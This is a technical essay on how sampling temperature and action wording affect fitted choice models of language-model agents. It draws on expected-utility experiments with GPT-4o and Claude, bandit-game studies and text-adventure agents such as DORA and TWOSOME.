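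The prior on β supplies the missing information by making some utility gaps more plausible than others. Under that prior, the typical gap between the best and worst options on a menu is 0.18 to 0.20 for claims and 0.10 to 0.12 for gambles. In effect, the fit divides the log-odds in the choices by gaps of roughly this size. Helzner notes that the uncertainty about log α shrank to about a third of its prior width in every condition, and concludes that the data drive the estimates. The data do influence the estimates a good deal, but the unit comes from an assumption about beliefs. Helzner's simulated tests cannot expose an error in that assumption, because they draw the true beliefs from the same prior that the fit uses. He acknowledges that the clean recovery of α depends on his priors and designs and that his proof does not guarantee it.

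Because the fit can adjust the beliefs it attributes to an agent, α measures how consistently the agent follows one set of values for the options, whether or not those values come from sensible reasoning about probabilities. An agent that always took the claim with the longest description could get a high α, because the fit could attribute to it favourable beliefs about long claims. Helzner similarly points out that the model can portray an agent that dislikes gambles with unknown odds as a highly consistent pessimist.

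### What gambles with stated probabilities add

An experimenter can avoid estimating an agent's beliefs by stating each gamble's probabilities in the prompt. If the agent accepts those probabilities, the only unknowns in a gamble's expected utility are the utilities of its consequences.

Suppose again that there are three consequences, and that the middle one has an unknown utility *u*. If the agent chooses between the best and the worst, each for certain, the log-odds of choosing the best equal α. If it chooses between the middle one and the worst, each for certain, the log-odds of choosing the middle one equal α*u*. Log-odds of 4 and 3 would therefore mean that α = 4 and *u* = 0.75. Helzner proves more generally that choices among gambles with stated probabilities determine both α and all the utilities, provided that the gambles are varied enough, there are at least as many of them as consequences,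 and overlapping menus connect them.

The proof assumes unlimited data, and with small samples the benefit nearly vanished. In 100 simulated experiments, Helzner tested the effect of replacing 25 of 50 choices among ordinary options with choices among gambles with stated probabilities. The gambles narrowed the credible intervals for the utilities by about 0.8%, but they did not reduce the error in the utility estimates or detectably improve the estimate of α. Increasing the number of ordinary choices from 25 to 50 cut the error in α by 27%. The simulated design was smaller than the language-model experiment, with 15 options described by five numbers each, so the belief weights were less free. Stated probabilities might help more where ordinary choices alone cannot determine α.

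Helzner did not use this extension with the language models, although eight of his 30 gambles had fully stated odds and would have allowed it. The choice model handled those eight like the rest, through an embedding of the language model's assessment.

### Two tasks at five temperatures

In the insurance task, the language model chose which of 30 claims to forward for investigation. In the gambling task, it chose from 30 urns, each holding 60 to 120 coloured balls, and the colour drawn paid $0, $1, $2 or $3. The model was told the contents of eight urns and given partial information about twelve, such as a minimum number of balls of some colour. For the other ten, it was told the count for only one colour, in the style of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 experiments on unknown probabilities.

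Each menu held two to four options. Helzner presented 100 menus three times each, with the options in shuffled positions, for 300 choices at each temperature. He shuffled them after a problem in an earlier pilot, described in *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, the first of several technical reports with that title. The pilot's software had silently recorded every unreadable reply as a choice of the first option. In the main experiment, the software recorded such replies as missing. This happened with 1 of 1,500 replies in GPT-4o's gambling task and 17 of 1,500 in Claude's insurance-claims task.

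GPT-4o ran at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1.5. Claude ran at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, because Anthropic's interface doesn't accept higher values. The temperature applied both when the model wrote its assessments and when it chose.

There is some doubt about which Claude model Helzner tested. The paper names Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout, but the configuration printed in the Claude insurance report (2026), from the same series, names Claude Sonnet 4, a later model. That report also gives the consequences of a claim as denial, partial approval and full approval, whereas the paper uses investigators' verdicts.

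### How far α fell

For GPT-4o's gambles, the median estimate of α fell each time the temperature was raised. Under the one-token rule, α is inversely proportional to T, so the last column of the table divides the estimate at T = 1 by T.

| Decoding temperature T | Median α | 90% credible interval | Predicted by 84/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110.4 | 74.4 to 167.2 | infinite |
| 0.3 | 106.9 | 72.6 to 163.8 | 280 |
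| 0.7 | 99.5 | 65.4 to 154.6 | 120 |
| 1 | 84.0 | 57.1 to 126.1 | 84 |
| 1.5 | 52.2 | 35.5 to 80.3 | 56 |

The intervals are wide, so the order of α at neighbouring temperatures is uncertain. The GPT-4o gamble report (2026) gives a 98% probability that α was higher at T = 0 than at T = 1.5, but only a 53% probability that it was higher at T = 0 than at T = 0.3. The probability that α fell with every increase in temperature is 9%.

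Helzner summarises each combination of model and task by the slope of a straight line through the five values of α.

| Model and task | Change in α per unit of T | 90% credible interval | Probability that the slope is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, claims | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, gambles | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 98% |
| Claude, claims | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 56% |
| Claude, gambles | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 77% |

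The slopes for claims and gambles are not on the same scale, so the gamble report's values of α, about 110 for gambles and 41 for claims, do not show that GPT-4o chose gambles more carefully. Under the model, utility gaps between gambles are smaller, so equally consistent choices give a larger α.

Claude's median α went up and down as the temperature rose. It was 70.5, 52.6, 73.2, 70.6 and 55.5 for claims, and 85.4, 56.1, 82.3, 53.0 and 66.4 for gambles. Helzner calculates that the claims experiment could reliably have detected only a slope of −36 or steeper, which would mean α roughly halving between T = 0 and T = 1. It would probably have missed a decline the size of GPT-4o's, so he treats the result as inconclusive.

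The Claude results are more informative about the one-token rule, which predicts that α falls fivefold between T = 0.2 and T = 1. Since α for claims was estimated at 55.5 at T = 1, the rule implies about 280 at T = 0.2. The estimate there was 52.6, and the upper end of its interval was 81.4. A fivefold fall would have been detectable in these data, although a gentle decline might not have been.

Simulated tests of the method also went less well for Claude's claims than the paper reports. Helzner set limits of 10% for average bias and 25% for typical error, both relative to the average true α. The Claude insurance report gives 26% and 52%, yet both it and the paper state that the tests met the limits. The intervals did better, containing the true value in 90% of 20 simulations. The true values in these simulations averaged about 19, far below the 53 to 73 estimated from Claude's choices, so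 the tests mostly covered a different range.

### Two slopes for the same gambles

The GPT-4o gamble report gives the slope of α against temperature as about −38 in the summary and −48.0 in the detailed analysis. The second figure is wrong because of an error in the code. The slope is the covariance of temperature and α divided by the variance of temperature, and both should use the same divisor. The code divides by 4 for the covariance and by 5 for the variance, which makes the slope 5/4 of its correct value. A line fitted to the five medians has a slope of about −38, which agrees with the paper. The error does not affect the probability that the slope is negative, but it does affect a table in the report that compares the models. The table lists Claude's gamble slope as −18.8, which is 5/4 of the paper's −15.0, beside the correct figure for GPT-4o.

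The same coding error affects a more consequential figure, the slope for GPT-4o's gambles when the report drops T = 1.5 to compare the models over a common range. The report gives −33.3, but with four temperatures the error inflates the slope by a factor of 4/3, so the correct value is about −25. The report describes the remaining decline as strong, but it estimates only a 77% probability that the slope is negative, the same as for Claude on this task. Most of the evidence that GPT-4o's gambling responded to temperature therefore comes from T = 1.5, a setting Claude could not use.

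The gamble report concludes that the temperature effect depends mainly on the choice of language model, but the paper calls the pattern only suggestive. It gives an 82% probability, apparently for the insurance task, that GPT-4o's slope is steeper than Claude's, and excluding the data at T = 1.5 hardly changes that figure.

### Why α did not fall as 1/T

The rule predicts that α for GPT-4o's gambles should fall fivefold between T = 0.3 and T = 1.5, but it fell only about twofold. The shortfall comes from the low temperatures. From T = 0.3 to T = 0.7, median α hardly changed, although the rule predicts a fall by a factor of 2.3. From T = 1 to T = 1.5, it fell by a factor of 1.6, close to the predicted 1.5.

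One likely reason is that α reflects every departure from the fitted utilities as noise, including departures not caused by sampling. The choice model gives each option a single expected utility. If GPT-4o prefers an urn when it is listed first but prefers another when the same urn is listed last, no set of utilities can account for both choices, and the fitted α is lower. The same happens if its preference between two urns depends on which others are offered. Lowering T does not remove these inconsistencies, so they limit how high α can go.

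Suppose, as an illustration, that an agent always chooses between two options whose fitted expected utilities differ by 0.035. On 2% of menus, the order of the options makes it favour the one with the lower utility. The logit of the option it favours is always 3 higher than the other's. At T = 0 the agent makes no sampling errors, but it still picks the lower-utility option 2% of the time. The log-odds of picking the higher-utility option are therefore 3.9, and dividing by 0.035 gives an α of 111. At temperatures of 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1.5, the same calculation gives 111, 96, 76 and 53.

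These values are close to GPT-4o's medians, even though the decoder follows the one-token rule exactly. The match is weak evidence that GPT-4o behaves this way, because there are three adjustable numbers and the intervals are so wide. But it shows that a small amount of misfit can hide the effect of temperature when T is low and sampling errors are rare.

Helzner simulated choices from the fitted model, compared them with the real ones, and found no sign of systematic misfit at any temperature. But the comparison used overall measures, such as the average probability of the chosen option, which the fit can match by adjusting α. Misfit that had already lowered α could therefore go unnoticed.

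The prior on α also flattens the curve. As in the two-planet game, perfectly consistent choices at T = 0 would push the estimate of α as high as the analysis allows, and here only the prior limits it. For gambles, Helzner chose a prior under which simulated agents would pick the best option about 76% of the time. It has a median of 33 and gives α about a 1 in 450 chance of exceeding 280.

Helzner refitted the data with three other priors on α, including a much wider one, to see how much the prior mattered. The steepest slope for GPT-4o's gambles across these refits was −44.8. The one-token rule would require a slope of about −170, even if α were no higher at T = 0 than at T = 0.3. The prior on α is therefore unlikely to explain most of the shortfall. However, the refits kept the same prior on the belief weights, and the fit can also account for more consistent choices through wider utility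 gaps instead of a higher α.

Temperature could also have affected α through the assessments. A higher T changes the text that the language model writes about each option, and so changes the numbers that represent the option in the choice model. If those numbers became a poorer guide to what the agent valued, α could fall even if the choices were no noisier. The assessments may also have affected the choices directly. The paper says the language model chose among its assessments, in which case noise in the assessments would carry over into the choices. However, the first technical report says the prompt presented the claim descriptions.

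Less reliable assessments at high temperatures would make α fall faster than 1/T, so they cannot explain why it fell more slowly. They could still explain part of the fall Helzner observed. He suggests holding the embedded assessments constant while changing the temperature. An experimenter could do this by generating the assessments once, at a single temperature, and varying T only for the choice.

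The existing data also allow a test that needs no theory of utility. Because each menu appeared three times in different orders, an analyst could count how often the language model chose the same option all three times. At T = 0, little of the disagreement among the three choices can come from sampling, so it would mostly measure the effect of order. If the model gives its choice in a single token, the log-probabilities of the options would also show how much randomness the decoder adds on each menu, which the analyst could compare with the fall in α.

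## Where in the agent the temperature is applied

Helzner's language models wrote assessments and then made choices, both at the same temperature. Many language-model agents divide a decision into more steps. One call to the model may summarise what has happened so far, another may guess how the world works, and a third may pick an action based on that guess. An experimenter can set a separate temperature for each call. In bandit games, researchers have raised the temperature when the model makes a choice, when it samples a belief about the machines, and when it predicts each machine's reward. The step at which the temperature is raised matters because noise in a belief can shrink as the agent learns, whereas noise added to a choice does not depend on how much the agent knows.

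### Temperature at the choice

Krishnamurthy and colleagues (*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, 2024) tested language models in bandit games at low and high temperatures and found that the models explored poorly under most prompt designs. They measured exploration with simple counts of which options an agent picked and when.

In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang and colleagues instead fitted a choice model that separates random from directed exploration. They also compared the language models with people who had played the same games.

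One game has two slot machines with fixed average payouts and lasts ten rounds. The human data came from 45 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who each played 20 games. The other game has four machines and lasts 300 rounds, and its average payouts drift, so a machine that was poor early on may later be the best. The human data came from 31 people in a laboratory. Each language model played 300 two-machine games and 15 four-machine games.

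The choice model assumes that the agent keeps an estimate Q of each machine's average payout, and a standard deviation S that expresses how unsure it is of that estimate. The probability of choosing machine *k* is then

$$P(k)=\frac{\exp\{\beta\,[Q_k+\varphi S_k+\rho I_k]\}}{\sum_j \exp\{\beta\,[Q_j+\varphi S_j+\rho I_j]\}}$$

Here *I*ₖ is 1 if the agent chose machine *k* on the previous round and 0 otherwise. A lower inverse temperature β means more random exploration, and a positive φ means directed exploration. A positive ρ means the agent tends to repeat its last choice.

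For an agent that answers with a single number, the one-token rule predicts that, for any given history, raising T will divide β by T and leave φ and ρ unchanged, because β multiplies everything in the brackets. Adding noise to the choice therefore cannot make the agent prefer unfamiliar machines.

Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 at low, default and high temperatures. In both games, the estimates of all three parameters shifted slightly, but their error bars overlapped heavily. The stability of φ and ρ is what the rule predicts. The stability of β is more surprising. GPT-4o-mini's β in the two-machine game was 0.206 in the main experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so a halving would have been obvious. (For DeepSeek, the low and high runs used a newer version of the model than the main experiment, so its comparison with the default may mix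 two changes.)

A likely explanation is that misfit hides the effect of temperature on β, as it may have done for Helzner's α. Zhang and colleagues also fitted the model to UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that always plays the machine with the highest optimistic estimate. Its β in the four-machine game was 0.057, against 0.168 for people, so an algorithm with no randomness looked about three times as noisy as a human. If the language models' logits are far apart, sampling errors will be rare at any ordinary temperature, and β will mostly measure misfit. For example, log-odds of 20 at T = 1 are still 13 at T = 1.5. Some models locked onto one planet, which makes such large gaps plausible, but the log-probabilities would settle whether they exist.

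### What thinking changed

Zhang and colleagues also compared models with and without reasoning before the choice. They invited the three older models to "think out loud". For the two reasoning models, they raised o3-mini's thinking setting from low to high and turned thinking on for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | β, two machines | φ, two machines | φ, four machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.29 | −0.26 → 0.11 | −8.0 → −10.5 |
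| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.26 → 0.30 | −0.11 → 1.67 | −6.1 → −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.27 → 0.32 | −0.22 → 2.55 | −4.4 → −3.5 |
| o3-mini | 0.38 → 0.42 | 1.20 → 2.56 | −6.6 → −4.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.15 → 0.45 | 0.36 → 1.10 | −4.2 → −2.9 |
| People | 0.44 | 1.08 | 0.88 |

With two machines, thinking raised φ in all five models, and in four of them φ reached or exceeded human levels. Choices also became more consistent. With four drifting machines, thinking raised φ in four of the five models, but φ stayed well below zero, so the models still avoided unfamiliar machines, while people sought them out.

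Directed exploration did not always reduce *regret*, the reward an agent loses by not playing the best machine every time. In the ten-round game, thinking increased Gemini 2.0 Flash's regret from 11.0 to 15.7 and DeepSeek-V3's from 10.9 to 16.6, perhaps because ten rounds leave little time to use what exploration reveals. In the 300-round game, thinking reduced regret in all five models. Gemini 2.0 Flash's regret fell from 3,686 to 1,504, about the same as the human regret of 1,509.

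Zhang and colleagues take the flat results across temperatures as evidence that these gains come from reasoning rather than randomness in the output. That seems right for φ, since temperature cannot directly raise it under the one-token rule. But they varied the temperature only for the older models. In a thinking model, temperature also affects the reasoning text, which changes what the final log-probabilities mean.

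### Temperature at a sampled belief

*Posterior sampling* instead puts the randomness in the agent's choice of hypothesis. The agent keeps a probability distribution over hypotheses about the world, draws one hypothesis at random, and acts as though it were true. After learning more, it updates the distribution and draws again. In a bandit game this is called Thompson sampling, after a 1933 paper. The agent draws a plausible average payout for each machine and plays the machine with the highest draw.

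Suppose the agent's beliefs about two machines are independent bell curves with means Q₁ and Q₂ and standard deviations S₁ and S₂. The difference between the two draws is also a bell curve, with mean Q₁ − Q₂ and variance S₁² + S₂². The agent plays machine 1 whenever that difference is positive, so

$$P(1)=\Phi\left(\frac{Q_1-Q_2}{\sqrt{S_1^2+S_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The gap between the estimates now counts in units of uncertainty. The same gap leads to erratic choices early on and steady ones later, with no change in any setting.

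Suppose an agent estimates machine A's payout at 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and compares A with a rival whose estimated payout is 6. The rival is either B, which the agent knows equally well, or C, which it has hardly tried and whose standard deviation is 3. If the noise is in the choice, this example assumes that the log-odds in favour of A are 2 at T = 1. If the noise is in the belief, it assumes that temperature acts on each bell curve as a whole, so doubling T doubles each curve's variance.

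| Where the noise is | T | Picks B over A | Picks C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | 1 | 12% | 12% |
| Choice | 2 | 27% | 27% |
| Belief | 1 | 0.2% | 26% |
| Belief | 2 | 2% | 32% |

When the noise is in the choice, the agent's stray plays go to B, which it already knows is worse, as often as to C, which might turn out to be better. But nearly all of them go to C when the noise is in the belief.

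Zhang and colleagues looked for this pattern in behaviour by fitting a second model to the two-machine game. In this model, one coefficient multiplies the gap divided by the total uncertainty, as in the formula for Thompson sampling. The coefficient was 0.88 for people, −0.18 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.71 for DeepSeek-V3. Thinking out loud raised DeepSeek-V3's coefficient to 0.64 but left GPT-4o-mini's almost unchanged. So people's choices became more consistent as they learned about the machines, while the two language models showed no such tendency when they answered directly.

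However, the coefficient is a rough guide. An agent that used Thompson sampling with the same beliefs as the fitted model would score 1, but the study's Thompson-sampling algorithm scored only 0.18, probably because it calculated uncertainty differently. In the model with β and φ, the same algorithm appeared to explore at random and avoid uncertainty, with a β of 0.22 and a φ of −1.8. A low β may therefore come from noisy beliefs rather than noisy choices.

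### Raising the temperature of the hypothesis

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, built a posterior-sampling agent from three calls to a language model. One call maintains a written summary of the agent's knowledge and uncertainty. Another reads the summary and writes a single hypothesis. The last call chooses the best action under that hypothesis. In a bandit game the hypothesis is a list of payout rates, and in the word-guessing game Wordle it is a candidate for the hidden word.

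Arumugam and Griffiths used a bandit with five machines, one paying out on 60% of plays and the others on 40%, and each run lasted 100 rounds. The agent used GPT-4o and began with a summary that treated every payout rate as equally plausible. They kept the summarising and acting calls at a temperature of 1 and tried four temperatures for the call that draws the hypothesis.

Even at a temperature of 1, many runs were close to greedy. The supposedly random hypothesis tended to favour whichever machine had produced the most successes so far. At 1.2 the agent explored more like the classical Thompson-sampling algorithm, and its regret over the 100 rounds was lower than the algorithm's.

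An agent that explores too little can still have low regret in a short game, because it sometimes settles early on a good machine. Arumugam and Griffiths therefore borrowed two other measures from Krishnamurthy and colleagues. *Suffix failure* at round *t* means that the agent never plays the best machine from that round to the end. The last column of the earlier table on Llama's button presses gives this measure at the halfway point. *Minimum action frequency* is how often the agent has played its least-used machine so far, scaled so that equal use of all machines gives 1.

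Suffix failures and minimum action frequency are more informative together. A high temperature at the choice can also prevent suffix failures, as it did for Llama at 1.5, but it keeps the agent playing bad machines throughout the game. An agent that becomes more certain about which machines are bad should gradually stop playing some of them, so its minimum action frequency should fall. Raising the temperature of the hypothesis brought the agent closer to classical Thompson sampling on both measures.

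The evidence is limited because there were only 20 runs at each temperature, compared with 1,000 for the classical algorithm. If 2 of 20 runs fail, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Arumugam and Griffiths write that it would be "presumptuous to make any sweeping claims" about which method performs better, and they present the experiment as a comparison of how the agents explore.

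Finding the best machine under each hypothesis was easy, so raising the temperature in the call that chose the action would probably have had much less effect. If the log-odds of the right answer given the hypothesis are 10, doubling T reduces them to 5, and the agent still acts on its hypothesis 99% of the time. An experimenter who read log-probabilities only at that last call would see near-certainty on every round, even though the agent's choices varied from run to run. In this design, the probability of an action is an average over all the hypotheses the agent might have drawn.

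### When the spread of hypotheses is wrong

Noise in an agent's beliefs follows its uncertainty only if the model's hypotheses become less varied as evidence accumulates, and they may not. Arumugam and Griffiths also tested their agent on RiverSwim, a game in which the agent can drift downstream to a tiny reward or swim upstream to a large one against a current that usually stops it from advancing. With a river of four positions and the reasoning model o1-mini, the agent kept correct counts of what had happened. But its hypotheses still gave appreciable probability to movements that never occur and included made-up rewards for them, and its regret kept growing at a steady rate. A higher temperature would probably not have helped, because the hypotheses were already too varied.

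Arumugam and Griffiths changed all three temperatures as well as the model in their tests on a shorter river, so the comparison alone can't separate the two effects. The agent did badly using GPT-4o with the hypothesis call at 0.5 and the other two calls at 0, and did well using o1-mini with all three calls at 1. They attribute the improvement to the better model, and they are probably right, because they saw GPT-4o misread probabilities and plan poorly even when its hypothesis was accurate.

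Posterior sampling also fails in a way that no temperature applied to the belief can fix. In another of their games, one of ten machines pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. An eleventh option pays at most 0.5, but the exact amount reveals which machine pays 1. The best plan is to take that option once and then always play the right machine. But under every valid hypothesis some machine pays 1, so an agent that acts on its hypothesis never takes the informative option. Noise applied to the choice would occasionally select it by accident. An agent that Arumugam and Griffiths designed to weigh expected loss against information gained took it immediately.

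### Temperature at a predicted reward

*Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the written beliefs. Its agent shows GPT-3.5 Turbo the history of play, asks it to predict each machine's reward in a separate call, and plays the machine with the highest prediction. Sampling makes the predictions vary, and this variation replaces the random draws in Thompson sampling. The agent starts at a high temperature and lowers it during the game, so that it explores more early on and less later.

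To test the schedule, Sun and colleagues used 16 machines, each described by four numbers, with rewards equal to a weighted sum of those numbers plus some noise. Games lasted 100 rounds. The falling temperature gave lower regret than any fixed temperature they tried. They explain that an agent with a low fixed temperature explores too little at the start, while a high one keeps it from exploiting what it has learned. That explanation is plausible, but they used the same test to pick the best schedule for their main experiments, each of which had only ten runs. The result shows that a well-chosen schedule can beat a fixed temperature on the task used to choose it.

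They also built an agent that predicts rewards at temperature 0 and adds randomness only when it chooses a machine. The further a machine's predicted reward is below the best prediction, the less likely the agent is to pick it. This agent had higher regret than the one with noisy predictions, though its results varied less between runs. In the published version, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) added Linear UCB, a standard algorithm that assumes the reward is a weighted sum. When the reward did take that form, Linear UCB beat the agent with noisy choices and performed about as well as the agent with noisy predictions. The comparison favours noise in the prediction, but the two agents may also have differed in how much noise they had, and only one had a tuned temperature schedule.

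A falling temperature is also a crude substitute for learning. The temperature depends on the round number, so in round 90 a machine the agent has never tried gets the same low temperature as one it has played 40 times. Any difference in noise between the two must come from the model's own predictions. The agent also predicts each machine's reward separately, so its 16 predictions may not fit any single hypothesis about how the four numbers determine the reward.

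### Telling the two kinds of noise apart

Moving the noise from the choice to the prediction may not change the choice probabilities if the predictions are equally noisy for every machine. Suppose each predicted reward carries independent noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, with the same width τ for all machines. Playing the machine with the highest prediction then gives exactly the Boltzmann probabilities with choice temperature τ. Choices made from a fixed set of predictions therefore can't show whether the noise was in the predictions or in the choice.

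"The temperature was raised" is therefore an incomplete description of an experiment. A reader also needs to know which call the change applied to, whether the variation in that call's output depends on how much the agent knows, and what temperatures the other calls used.

An experimenter can check that last point without playing a game, by telling the model that a machine has paid out on 3 of 5 plays, drawing many hypotheses from the model about the payout rate, and repeating the exercise with 30 of 50. If all payout rates were equally plausible beforehand, correct draws would have a standard deviation of about 0.17 in the first case and 0.07 in the second. If the model's draws vary equally in both cases, it is adding noise that doesn't depend on the amount of evidence, and a temperature that corrects the spread after 5 plays will leave it wrong after 50.

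## Actions that can be written in more than one way

In a text adventure game, an agent might pick up a lamp by typing "take lamp", "get lamp" or "pick up the lamp". The game treats all of these as the same action, but the language model gives each string its own probability. The probability of the action is therefore a sum over strings:

$$P(a)=\sum_{y\,:\,\psi(y)=a} P(y)$$

Here *y* is a string the model could write, and ψ is the program that converts strings into actions. P(*y*) is the product of the probabilities of the string's tokens, each given the tokens before it. In the two-planet game each action was a single token, X or Y, so the sum had one term and sampling at temperature T divided the log-odds by T. This rule can fail when several strings convert to the same action.

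### How temperature can reverse a ranking

Suppose the model can write action A in only one way, with probability 0.5, and action B in five ways, each a single token with probability 0.1. At T = 1, the agent picks A and B equally often.

Decoding at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If action A has one spelling with probability 0.5 and action B has five spellings with probability 0.1 each, then at T = 2, before rescaling, A's weight is √0.5 ≈ 0.71 and the combined weight of B's spellings is 5 × √0.1 ≈ 1.58.

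| Decoding temperature T | Picks A | Picks B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 17% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 31% | 69% |

The log-odds of B over A are log 5 − (log 5)/T. The first term comes from the number of B's spellings and does not depend on temperature. The second comes from the gap in log-probability between A's spelling and any one of B's, and it shrinks as T rises.

Under the Boltzmann model, no choice temperature can make the less rewarding option more likely. Raising the sampling temperature from T = 0.5 to T = 2 changes the most likely action from A to B, even though the prompt and the model's logits stay the same. An observer who recorded only the actions could reasonably conclude that the agent had a new objective.

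Multiplying the measured log-odds by T also gives wrong answers here, although it recovers their value at T = 1 for one-token actions. The data from T = 2 would imply that the agent picks B 83% of the time at T = 1, and the data from T = 0.5 would imply 31%. Truncation causes a similar distortion even at T = 1. A top-p of 0.75 keeps A and three spellings of B, so the agent picks A 62.5% of the time.

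An experimenter who can read the log-probabilities of all six tokens at T = 1 can avoid these errors by calculating each token's probability at the new temperature and then adding the probabilities of each action's spellings.

### Choosing among complete commands

Raising the temperature can change an agent's wording without changing its actions. Gurjar and colleagues point out that a string sampled at a high temperature may mean the same as the usual one or may not be a valid command. Conversely, "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but can lead to very different games.

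The DORA Explorer method adds randomness to the choice among complete commands. At each step of a text game, the language model first decides whether to explore or take its greedy action. If it explores, it lists 20 candidate commands, and the program discards any that the agent has already used in response to the same observation. The program gives each remaining command a score *s* and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ*s*). The model chooses the value of λ, an inverse temperature that acts on whole commands.

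The program computes the average and variance of the log-probabilities of each command's tokens, then rescales each quantity so that the lowest value on the list becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The score is 0.8 times the rescaled average minus 0.2 times the rescaled variance. Gurjar and colleagues found that commands containing a few very unlikely tokens were often malformed, and the variance term lowers the scores of these commands.

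Because of this rescaling, λ does not measure how strongly the model prefers one command to another. Suppose the list contains two commands with equal variances, and λ is 2.5, the median value the models chose. The program picks the command with the higher average 88% of the time, whether its average is higher by 0.01 or by 10.

In the five-button game, DORA used a schedule that raised λ over time. It pressed the best button 70% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary sampling at T = 1.5. Its regret was 28.7, compared with 34.6 for ordinary sampling. With 20 runs of each method, this is weak evidence of an advantage. A small difference is unsurprising because each action in this game has essentially one wording.

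The comparison in TextWorld, a text game about finding and preparing ingredients, is more informative. The table gives scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Method | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Mistral Small 22B |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 39 | 28 | 60 |
| T = 0.3 | 34 | 24 | 55 |
| T = 0.7 | 31 | 27 | 40 |
| T = 1 | 14 | 18 | 6 |
| T = 1.5 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| T = 2 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| DORA | 45 | 45 | 74 |

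No temperature above zero improved on greedy decoding for any model, and Gurjar and colleagues saw more invalid or incoherent commands at higher temperatures. DORA improved on greedy decoding by 17 points for Qwen, 13 for Mistral and 5 for Llama. Llama's gain could be chance, since its DORA score in the main experiment had a standard error of 7 points. Llama also chose to explore on only 4% of steps, compared with 42% for Qwen.

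DORA differs from plain sampling in several ways, so these gains do not all come from moving the randomness to whole commands. In a test with Qwen, Gurjar and colleagues kept the candidate lists but picked from them uniformly at random. The score fell from 45 to 15, well below the 29 that Qwen achieved with an ordinary prompt, so scoring the candidates is important. None of their tests kept the scores while allowing repeated commands, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from forbidding repeats.

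DORA also does not fully solve the problem of multiple wordings. The filter appears to compare the text of commands, so "take lamp" and "get lamp" could both be on the list, which would give the same action two chances of being selected.

### Scoring a fixed list of actions

If the experimenter knows every available action, the model doesn't have to generate any text. The experimenter appends each action's string to the prompt separately and adds up the log-probabilities of the string's tokens. Exponentiating each total gives that string's probability, and dividing each probability by the sum of the probabilities gives a distribution over the actions.

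The scored string should include the token that ends the reply. Otherwise, the score for "go" includes the probability of every longer command that begins with "go", such as "go north", so a short command can never score lower than a longer one that begins with it.

*True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in TWOSOME, an agent for a cooking game and a simulated household. The program scores each valid action with the language model LLaMA-7B, samples one from the resulting distribution, and trains the model on the rewards. TWOSOME cannot produce an invalid action, and its choice probabilities are known exactly because the program samples from the distribution it has calculated.

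For an agent that writes its own commands, the same calculation gives only the probability of each string, given that the agent writes one of the strings on the list. If an experimenter in the earlier example lists A and only one spelling of B, the calculation gives A a probability of 0.5/0.6, or 83%, although the agent picks A half the time.

### Dividing by length

Each extra token multiplies a command's probability by a number below 1, so long commands tend to score lower than short ones. Tan and colleagues noticed that this could penalise the best action just because its name was long. They tried dividing each command's total log-probability by its number of tokens, and then by its number of words.

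Suppose the probabilities of three commands are 0.30 for "wait", 0.19 for "chop" and 0.05 for "pick up the tomato". In LLaMA's vocabulary, "chop" is two tokens and "pick up the tomato" is five. Each of the three methods ranks the commands in a different order.

| Command | No division | Divided by tokens | Divided by words |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 56% | 23% | 31% |
| chop | 35% | 34% | 20% |
| pick up the tomato | 9% | 43% | 49% |

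Tan and colleagues consider it slightly excessive to divide a command's log-probability by its number of tokens. In their game, the model wrote "chop" as two tokens. "Ch" had a probability of up to 20%, and "op" then followed with a probability of 90% to 99%. The second token therefore hardly lowers the command's probability, but counting it halves the average log-probability. They preferred dividing by the number of words, and report that this made training faster and more stable.

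Dividing a log-probability by a length *N* raises the probability to the power 1/*N*, which in effect gives each command its own temperature, equal to its length. This is a legitimate way to design an agent, and TWOSOME chooses with the resulting probabilities. But an agent that writes its own commands does not sample this way, so length-adjusted scores are a poor measure of how randomly it chooses. A choice temperature fitted to them would partly measure the lengths of the commands.

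### When wordings compete

Even among strings of equal length, a string's probability depends on how common its wording is. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. The whirlpool bath is the only sensible option, but a language model assigns much of the probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list, so "whirlpool bath" can score lower than "puddle".

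In another example from Holtzman and colleagues, GPT-3 had to explain why a bar had closed. It gave "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and a version with 3:30 about −20, so the first was roughly 55 times as likely, although the two mean nearly the same thing. When they reversed the question and scored the statement that the bar had closed, given each explanation, both scores were about −12. The scored string was now the same in both cases, so the two wordings no longer competed for probability.

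"Surface Form Competition" proposed dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a generic lead-in, such as the word "because" alone. This favors answers that the question makes more likely and removes the advantage of common phrases. The method gave the best results on most of the paper's tests, but no scoring rule was best on all of them. The table shows the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on three tests.

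| Test | Total log-probability | Average per token | Relative to a generic lead-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 61% | 57% | 67% |
| Continuing a passage (HellaSwag) | 58% | 77% | 54% |
| School science (ARC Easy) | 74% | 67% | 63% |

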